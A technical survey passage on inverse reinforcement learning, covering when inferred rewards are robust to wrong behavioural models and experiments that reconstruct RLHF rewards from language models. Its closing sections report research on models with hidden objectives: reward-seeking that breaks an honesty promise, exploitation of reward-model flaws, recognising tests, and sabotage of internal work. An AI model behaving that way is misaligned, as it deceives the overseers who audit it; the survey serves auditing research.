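Suppose the data are unlimited, and let L(θ) be the average of −log π(a | s; θ) over the person's choices, under the assumed model. The observer's θ̃ minimises L, so by the curvature assumption L(θ*) is at least L(θ̃) + (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². The person's own policy gives their choices the highest possible average log-probability, so L(θ*) exceeds L(θ̃) by at most the KL divergence at θ*. Combining these two inequalities gives the bound.

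The one-state example is consistent with both this theorem and the pessimistic ones. If its reward is (θ, −θ), with θ* = 0.01, and a small bias makes the agent behave as if θ were −0.01, then the KL divergence is 0.0002. Since c is about 1 near zero, the bound allows a squared error of 0.0004, which equals the actual squared error, 0.02². Hong and colleagues would call that negligible, but it is the worst error possible by STARC distance. A machine trained on the learned reward takes the wrong action every time and loses 0.02 at each step.

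### How much the log-concavity condition excludes

Log-concavity doesn't always hold, although it seems natural. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, who would never switch to vanilla because the reward for chocolate rose. They also found a 3 × 3 gridworld that breaks the condition. Going up is the best move there when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. As θ increases, the probability of going up falls and then rises again, which a log-concave function can't do.

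The condition also excludes shaping. Shaping leaves the policy unchanged, so log π is flat in the direction of a shaping term and c is zero. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single θ fits best, and they set the ambiguity of rewards aside as a separate topic. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems don't have a unique best fit, and that Hong and colleagues' paper hardly examines when strong log-concavity holds. The optimistic theorem therefore doesn't refute the pessimistic ones about discount rates and transitions, because its assumptions exclude the rewards that those theorems depend on.

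Even where shaping is impossible, the graph can be nearly flat. In the discount table, the agent's behaviour at 0.98 hardly differs from what the model predicts at 0.99 for the true values of 10 and 4. The KL divergence, averaged equally over the two cells, is only 0.0024, but the squared error of the inferred values is 196. The fit barely changes when the values of coffee and tea rise together. The curvature of the averaged log-probability, which is all the three-step argument requires, is only about 0.000024 in that direction, so 2/c is about 84,000. The inequality still holds because the bound, though linear, is loose enough to permit an error this large.

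For two biases, Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence itself. If the person's discount rate is γ* and the observer assumes γ̃, it is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ( (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*) )

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. A similar bound for mistaken beliefs about transitions is proportional to the size of the mistake. With two actions, rewards up to 10 and rates of 0.98 and 0.99, the formula gives 2,000. It guarantees that the divergence shrinks as the model improves, and says little about how large it is for any particular model.

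### Simulated biases and ten human players

The experiments also support this optimism. In three gridworlds, an agent could head for a distant goal worth an unknown θ, or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. On 30% of moves it went in a direction it hadn't chosen. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated this risk and people who were too short-sighted, then inferred θ with a model that had neither bias. The error in θ grew less than linearly with the KL divergence, without sudden jumps.

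They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's position, and the simulated players either misjudged the power of the engines or hadn't finished learning the game.

For human data, the researchers recorded ten people playing and trained a program to copy them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the policy learned from the players, and the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate.

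This is good evidence that ordinary biases don't behave like the billionfold quirk, but weaker evidence about reward inference in general. Each experiment had a single unknown number, so no rewards could rise and fall together as coffee and tea do in the table. The "person" in the last experiment was a program that pooled ten players. The models got better by blending in the right answer, which nobody can do for a person whose policy they are still trying to explain. Skalse and Abate cite a broader empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021), who tried many biases from psychology. In that study, wrong models led to large errors in the reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved.

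### Which limits on the reward restore robustness

Behaviour reveals only the product of β and the reward, so nearly random choices don't show that the stakes are low. A choice probability of 0.505 could come from an agent to whom the choice hardly matters, or from an agent with β = 0.001 for whom the actions are worth 10 and −10. Similarly, a patient who has no idea which of two pills works will choose almost at random, although a great deal depends on the choice. Someone who wants to use IRL might object that the impossibility results need either stakes close to zero or enormous potentials, and that real preferences have neither. These examples weaken the part of the objection about stakes.

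Very large differences in reward also cause trouble. If coffee is worth 100 and tea 40, a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 turns left in cell 2 about once in 5 × 10^21 visits. If tea is worth −50, it turns left even less often, but nobody will ever observe enough visits to tell the two cases apart.

In a finite environment, close policies under the Boltzmann model come from close rewards if no entry of the reward exceeds some maximum and the part of the reward that affects the policy ordering is no smaller than some minimum. Within these limits, the model pairs policies with these policy-relevant parts one to one and continuously, over a closed and bounded set. By a standard theorem of analysis, the inverse mapping is then continuous too. The same reasoning covers small errors in the discount rate and the transition probabilities.

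This restores robustness in principle, but the errors may have to be very small. If shaping for the rate γ changes no reward entry by more than B, the potentials can't exceed B/(1 − γ). Reading the reward at a rate that is 0.01 lower then leaves a bonus of at most 0.01 × B/(1 − γ). This bound is B/10 for γ = 0.9 and B for γ = 0.99, so even a strict limit on the size of rewards gives little protection when the agent is patient. In a related problem, Lazzati and Metelli show that an observer who guards against the worst compatible reward gets no guidance if rewards can be arbitrarily large, because every policy then has an unlimited worst-case loss.

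Narrowing the set of candidate rewards helps more, provided the set still contains the true reward. In the corridor, assuming that only drinks have value removes both shaping and S'-redistribution. Skalse and Abate agree that such restrictions may avoid their negative results, but the demonstrations can't confirm that the true reward satisfies the restrictions. They also describe a probabilistic version. If the true reward lies in some set with probability 95%, the algorithm picks from that set whenever it can, and the model is ε-robust on the set, then the error is at most ε with probability at least 95%. The set might contain all sufficiently simple rewards, for example.

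### An expert who lives in a different environment

Sometimes the observer knows the transition probabilities of one environment, and the expert was acting in another. The usual example is a self-driving car that learns from recordings of a different car. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study an MCE learner that matches how often the expert visits each state. They compare the policy it learns with the one it would have learned from an expert in its own environment, and prove that

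difference in true return ≤ γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × d

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and d is the largest difference between the two environments' transition probabilities for any one action, summed over the possible next states.

A three-state example shows how a small difference between the expert's and learner's environments can lower the learner's return. From the start, one action leads to a good state worth 1 at every step, and the other leads to a bad state worth −1. Both states are permanent. In the expert's environment, the first action fails with probability 0.1 and leads to the bad state, while in the learner's it never fails. The expert always takes the first action and ends up in the bad state 10% of the time. To match those frequencies, the learner takes the second action 10% of the time. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is 7.2, whereas always taking the first action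 would earn 9.

Viano and colleagues bound the return of the policy that the learner trains alongside the reward, so their result is not directly comparable to the theorem about transition functions, though it looks milder. A policy that visits the same states as the expert can do tolerably well whatever the learned reward is. In their example, the learned reward is better than the policy, because it still ranks the good state above the bad one and an agent optimised for it would earn the full 9. This ranking reverses once the failure rate passes one half. If the first action fails 60% of the time, it is still the expert's best choice, but the expert mostly ends up in the bad state, so the learner infers that the bad state is better.

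Their remedy is to train the learner against an imaginary opponent that takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst possible move. The learner can then attribute the expert's bad outcomes to the opponent. In the three-state example, an opponent that intervenes 10% of the time eliminates the loss.

In gridworlds with up to 20% random movement in the expert's environment, ordinary MCE learning got worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust version stayed much closer to an agent trained on the true reward. With little mismatch, the robust version sometimes did slightly worse because it guarded against a larger mismatch than was present. The main comparison uses the best of several values of α. To choose α in practice, the user needs a rough estimate of how different the two environments are.

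### Inferring rationality along with the reward

A wrong behavioural model does a lot of damage, but we can't infer the right one from the data along with the reward without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair of a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into policies and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the policy p(R).

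Any reward then fits any policy, since for every reward some planner produces that policy. The agent that walks to the coffee could be a rational agent that likes coffee, an agent with no preferences and a planner that always outputs "right", a greedy agent that gets a reward of 1 for each step to the right, or an agent that hates coffee and always acts against its own preferences. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that for any policy a machine adopts in this state of ignorance, there is a reward for which the policy's regret is at least half the largest possible.

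Scientists usually resolve such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the pair. Any pair that fits already contains the policy, because applying p to R gives it, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into an empty explanation, such as the planner that ignores its reward. In any reasonable programming language, the empty explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit.

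The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to include details such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for wine, and why the same number has a stronger effect for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as an argument and a conjecture, not a proof.

The backwards explanation is the most troublesome for a tester. Negating both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour the same in every environment, because the two minus signs cancel. Adding a wall, changing the discount rate or making the floor slippery therefore can't separate the two explanations, although such changes can separate rewards when the observer knows how the agent plans. A machine that maximised the negated reward would try to keep the agent away from coffee.

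Ruling this out requires an assumption about people that cannot be inferred from any amount of their behaviour, such as that they usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They point out that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what somebody else wants and when that person is being irrational.

Later work gets the assumption from sources other than the demonstrations. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps but ran into serious practical difficulties. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses supervised learning to predict rewards directly from behaviour, even when it is far from optimal. Supervised learning needs examples whose rewards are already known, so its predictions for a new person depend on that person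 making the same kinds of mistakes as the agents in the examples.

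## Tests on rewards reconstructed from language models

Developers train chatbots and other language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a network called a reward model learns to score responses as those people would, and the language model then practises getting high scores. Researchers can therefore run IRL on an expert whose training reward is on their own computer. The test takes four steps:

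1. Train a language model, the baseline, on a known reward model.
2. Collect responses to the same prompts from the baseline and the trained model.
3. Run an IRL algorithm on the responses without giving it the reward model.
4. Compare the learned reward with the reward model. Then train a fresh copy of the baseline on the learned reward and compare it with the trained model.

### Reward as a change in behaviour

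RLHF usually penalises the model for moving away from the baseline. For a prompt x and a response y, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ R(x, y) ] − α KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_0(· | x) )

where π_0 is the baseline and α is the weight of the KL penalty. The best policy is

π_E(y | x) = π_0(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / α) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann formula with the baseline's probabilities as a starting point. Taking logarithms gives

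R(x, y) / α = log( π_E(y | x) / π_0(y | x) ) + log Z(x)

Suppose the baseline answers a prompt politely 20% of the time and rudely 80% of the time, and training changes this to 50% each. Polite answers become 2.5 times as common and rude ones 0.625 times as common, so the reward for a polite answer must be higher by log 4 = 1.39, in units of α. An observer who saw only the trained model might infer that it was indifferent between the two.

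The log-ratio in this formula is the counterpart of Rawat and Rust's trivial reward. In a problem with only one step, it is also the correct reward, apart from the scale α and a constant for each prompt. In practice, it is hard to estimate for responses that both models rarely produce.

The constants never change which response to a prompt is best, but they can distort a correlation computed over several prompts, as shaping can when trajectories have different starting states. Suppose two responses to one prompt have true rewards of 1 and 2, and two responses to another have 3 and 4. A learned reward that adds 5 to both responses to the first prompt gives 6, 7, 3 and 4. Its Spearman correlation with the true reward is −0.6, although training on either reward would produce the same model.

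### IR³

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, turn this formula into a guessing game. A network sees five responses to one prompt, four from the baseline and one from the trained model, and learns to pick out the trained model's response:

P(response i is the trained model's) = exp(R(x, y_i)) / Σ_j exp(R(x, y_j))

Z(x) and the baseline's probabilities cancel under Bayes' rule, so the method requires only samples from the two models. If each model in the example above gives one answer, and one answer is polite and the other rude, the chance that the polite one came from the trained model is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%. A reward difference of 1.39 gives the same probability.

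The baseline was Llama-2-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on five reward models in turn, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds:

| Reward model | Spearman | Pearson | Pairs in the right order | Agreement on the top tenth | Win rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 0.91 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 49.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 48.9% |
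| RM-HH | 0.87 | 0.89 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 48.5% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 45.8% |

(The paper's introduction puts the Spearman correlation at 0.89 or more in every case, which conflicts with its own results.)

Agreement on the top tenth is the overlap between the 10% of responses that each reward scores highest. Beigi and colleagues include it because an overall correlation can miss disagreements among those responses. The overlap is surprisingly large, since two normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.89 would share only about two-thirds of their top tenth. If the figure instead counts every response that both rewards place on the same side of the cutoff, scores with that correlation would agree on about 93% of responses, and unrelated scores would agree on 82%.

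In the experiments that varied the amount of data, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of responses to 0.89 with 50,000, and stayed there with 100,000. A larger network didn't help either. Beigi and colleagues suggest that the responses contain too little information. If the test pools responses to different prompts, unknown constants for each prompt could also lower the correlation.

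### Training the model again

Beigi and colleagues also ran a retraining test, because a learned reward can match the true one on average and still differ where it matters for training. They trained the baseline on each learned reward, with the same algorithm and settings as the original training. GPT-4 then compared responses from the new model and the originally trained one. The new model won 45.8% to 49.2% of the comparisons, where 50% means GPT-4 had no overall preference.

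Correlation and win rate rank the five reward models in the same order. This is more encouraging than the weak relation that Metz and colleagues found in simulated robots, though most of the differences in win rate are within the margin of error. For ArmoRM-8B, the 95% interval for the win rate is 43.3% to 48.3%, so the judge slightly preferred the original.

In a further comparison, the average true reward was 2.15 for the baseline, 4.41 for the retrained model and 4.55 for the original, so retraining recovered 94% of the gain. The KL divergence between the retrained and original models was only 0.024, but this is less impressive given that the baseline's was only 0.046.

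Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on the pairs of responses without first learning a separate reward, did slightly better, with a win rate of 49.6%. A close copy of the original model is therefore not strong evidence for any particular reward network. *PoEM* (2026) also reports that language models trained on different rewards often differ in only a few directions, even when the rewards have no simple relation, so two different rewards might produce models that a judge can't easily tell apart.

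Using the same settings also means that the retrained model searches for high rewards no harder than the original did. Suppose half of the baseline's responses are good, almost half are poor and one in 10,000 is gibberish. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −5, and the learned reward is right except that it gives gibberish 5. The formula above predicts how often a model trained on the learned reward will produce gibberish:

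| Weight of the penalty, α | Share of gibberish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.25 | Over 99.9% |

If the original training used α = 1, retraining with the same α would give a win rate close to 50% and would not reveal the error. Weaker penalties, longer training, a different starting model and new kinds of prompt would all test the learned reward more severely. The guessing game recovers R/α, not R, so a tester who changes the penalty has to know how strong the original one was.

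### Matching the labels or matching the reward

An earlier study, *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), used much smaller models and a single goal. It trained two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. The known reward was the score of a toxicity classifier. The IRL method learned to score non-toxic text above toxic text, with a double penalty for ranking a pair the wrong way round.

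Measured against human labels, the learned rewards classified online comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. Both were slightly more accurate than the known reward, but a learned reward that corrects the classifier's mistakes is a worse reconstruction of the classifier. The training pool was also unusually clean. It held 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic sentences from a labelled data set, which Joselowitz and colleagues describe as "perfect demonstrations".

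The larger model's learned reward did less well in a direct comparison with the known reward, agreeing with it on 72.0% of the test comments. A failed reward from another run, which classified every comment as non-toxic, agreed on 64.2%. However, some of the learned reward's disagreement may be harmless. It classified about 61% of the comments as toxic, while the known reward classified about 36% as toxic, so part of the difference may be only in where zero falls. Adding a constant to the learned reward would shift its zero point without affecting training.

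Rewording a comment revealed a different kind of error. For a polite notice about deleting a Wikipedia article, the known reward barely changed, from 5.21 to 5.28, but the learned rewards fell from 14.29 to 6.62 and from 18.28 to 7.75. All these scores are positive, so a test of classification accuracy would count them all as correct.

Joselowitz and colleagues then trained models on the learned rewards, and measured how often these models produced toxic text:

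| Model | Before RLHF | Trained on the known reward | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

The result for the larger model is weak evidence about its learned reward. The original training had lowered toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, so a reward that did nothing would also have come close to the original training's toxicity level.

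In some runs, RLHF barely changed the model's behaviour, and the reward learned by IRL then failed to identify toxic text. Those models showed little sign of having learned to avoid toxicity, so a reward that ignored toxicity might have described them fairly well, despite differing from the known training reward. Comparing the learned reward with the training reward therefore can't distinguish a failure of IRL from a failure of the original training.

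### Narrowing down the reward

Joselowitz and colleagues also found eight learned rewards that classified text about equally well but gave it very different scores. The same group at Imperial College London later tried to reduce this ambiguity.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply Bayesian IRL to language models. Their audit has three stages:

1. Infer a distribution over rewards from pairs of responses, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features taken from the language model.
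2. Update it over five rounds of new data, and check where it is still uncertain.
3. Train the baseline on the average reward, and compare the result with a model trained on the known reward.

They tested it on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, mostly with a toxicity classifier as the known reward. The learned reward scored the trained model's response above the baseline's in 75.2% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77.3% for an 8-billion-parameter one. When a helpfulness reward model replaced the classifier, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

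In the retraining stage, a model trained on the reward from the first round avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on the rewards from rounds two to five wrote fluent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the known reward.

The distribution also narrowed greatly over the five rounds, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that the reward had become less ambiguous. But a distribution can narrow around a wrong answer. In their comparison with a single round, the five-round distribution was far narrower but ordered slightly fewer pairs correctly (75.2% against 76.0%).

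Their uncertainty measure did detect one kind of shortcut. When they inserted irrelevant marker words into some prompts, the measure separated an affected response from an unaffected one about 87% of the time, while the toxicity score alone did little better than chance. Uncertainty also correlated with a response's distance from the training data (0.989), but this result is less informative because the variance of a weighted sum grows as its features move away from their averages, whether or not the learned weights are right.

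Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on difficult pairs. Their failure-aware IRL adds a second component to the reward, which trains only on pairs that the current reward gets wrong or scores almost equally, and must separate them by a wider margin. They prove that this stricter requirement leaves fewer possible rewards, but it may exclude the true reward if two responses really are almost equally good.

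The experiments used four models with 135 million to 410 million parameters and 20,000 pairs of responses for each. For the largest model, the results included:

| Method | AUC (higher is better) | Distance from the known reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum entropy IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, using toxicity labels to find errors | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

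AUC is the probability that the learned reward scores a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one. The distance is a simplified version of STARC, which shifts and rescales the two sets of scores before comparing them. If the scores were normally distributed, distances of 0.628 and 0.822 would correspond to correlations of about 0.80 and 0.66.

The version without labels has the best AUC but the worst distance, although the paper's text describes its distance as the lowest. The two tests can rank versions differently because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the distance also depends on the gaps between them. Forcing nearly equal scores apart may improve the order but distort the gaps.

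Patel and colleagues also retrained one of the smaller models. It produced toxic text about 6% of the time with a failure-aware reward, 9% with a standard IRL reward and 4% with the known reward. The table describes a different model, so these results don't settle which measure to trust.

### When nobody knows the reward

An auditor would like to use these methods on a model whose objective is unknown. Researchers already infer values without a reward model to compare them with. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for example, uses a language-model agent's actions and a Boltzmann choice rule to estimate how much the agent values each state.

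Without a reference reward, an auditor can't compute a correlation, the overlap in the top tenth or the true reward lost after retraining. The auditor can still retrain the baseline and compare its responses with the original model's. But DPO produces a close match too, so this comparison tests how well the learned reward reproduces known behaviour and is weaker evidence of what the model will do elsewhere. Beigi and colleagues also describe a way to find which features of a learned reward a model is exploiting, but it needs about 100 to 500 examples of the exploit, so, as they acknowledge, someone must already know roughly what to look for.

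The behavioural model would also be less reliable. In the IR³ experiments, one reward model and a penalty for leaving a known baseline produced the whole change in behaviour, whereas commercial training has several stages. According to *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), major model families began to include reinforcement learning by default after DeepSeek-R1, often replacing the reward model with automatic checks, such as whether an answer is correct. An outside auditor may not have access to the model from before a given stage.

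Even with the right baseline, the contrast shows only what training changed. If the baseline already favoured one political party and training didn't change that, the two models' responses would be equally biased, and the learned reward would assign no value to the bias. An auditor who read that reward could wrongly conclude that the trained model was neutral. Many models also work as agents over long tasks with multiple steps, where potential shaping and uncertain transitions make the reward ambiguous again.

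Even a perfect reconstruction of the training reward would not prove that the model pursues that reward. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* that developers can train a model to show particular behaviours but do not control the objective it learns. They define a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including ones outside its training.

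Ordinary prompts may never reveal which of two rewards a language model is pursuing, and *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats the question of when a model's behaviour identifies its reward as open. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study the difference between a model that does what its developers intend and one that does whatever it expects the automatic grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two models give the same responses, so IRL on those responses can't tell them apart.

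Højmark and colleagues separate them by changing what the model believes about the grader. They train two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims about the grader, then give both copies the same task. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. They tested a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run without safety training. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

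This serves the same purpose as a second environment in IRL. But the auditor has to suspect the grader before designing such a test, and some models recognise when they are being tested. Other objectives may appear only in particular settings. For example, the AI company Anthropic trained models that sabotaged its internal work but generally behaved normally in other use.

A blind test would be a useful step between the existing experiments and a real audit. In a study by Marks and colleagues (Anthropic, 2025), one team gave a model a hidden objective and four other teams tried to find it. The first team trained the model on invented documents about 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new ones described in a prompt,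 so it had learned to seek high scores from reward models in general. The three teams with access to the training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, didn't.

None of the four IRL studies above used a hidden objective like this. A reward learned from ordinary prompts might score chocolate in recipes highly but still miss the general goal. A tester could check this with prompts that include a news article about a newly discovered mistake, such as a preference for unnecessary code blocks. The hidden objective makes the model start adding code blocks once the article appears in its prompt. A learned reward that captured this objective should score code blocks higher after the article than before it.

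Suitable models are now available. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the auditing game's model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with hidden behaviours that the models don't admit to when asked. These would still be easier to audit than some real cases. Marks and colleagues warn that auditing may work less well when a behaviour comes from many scattered influences in training than when a small set of documents describes it explicitly.
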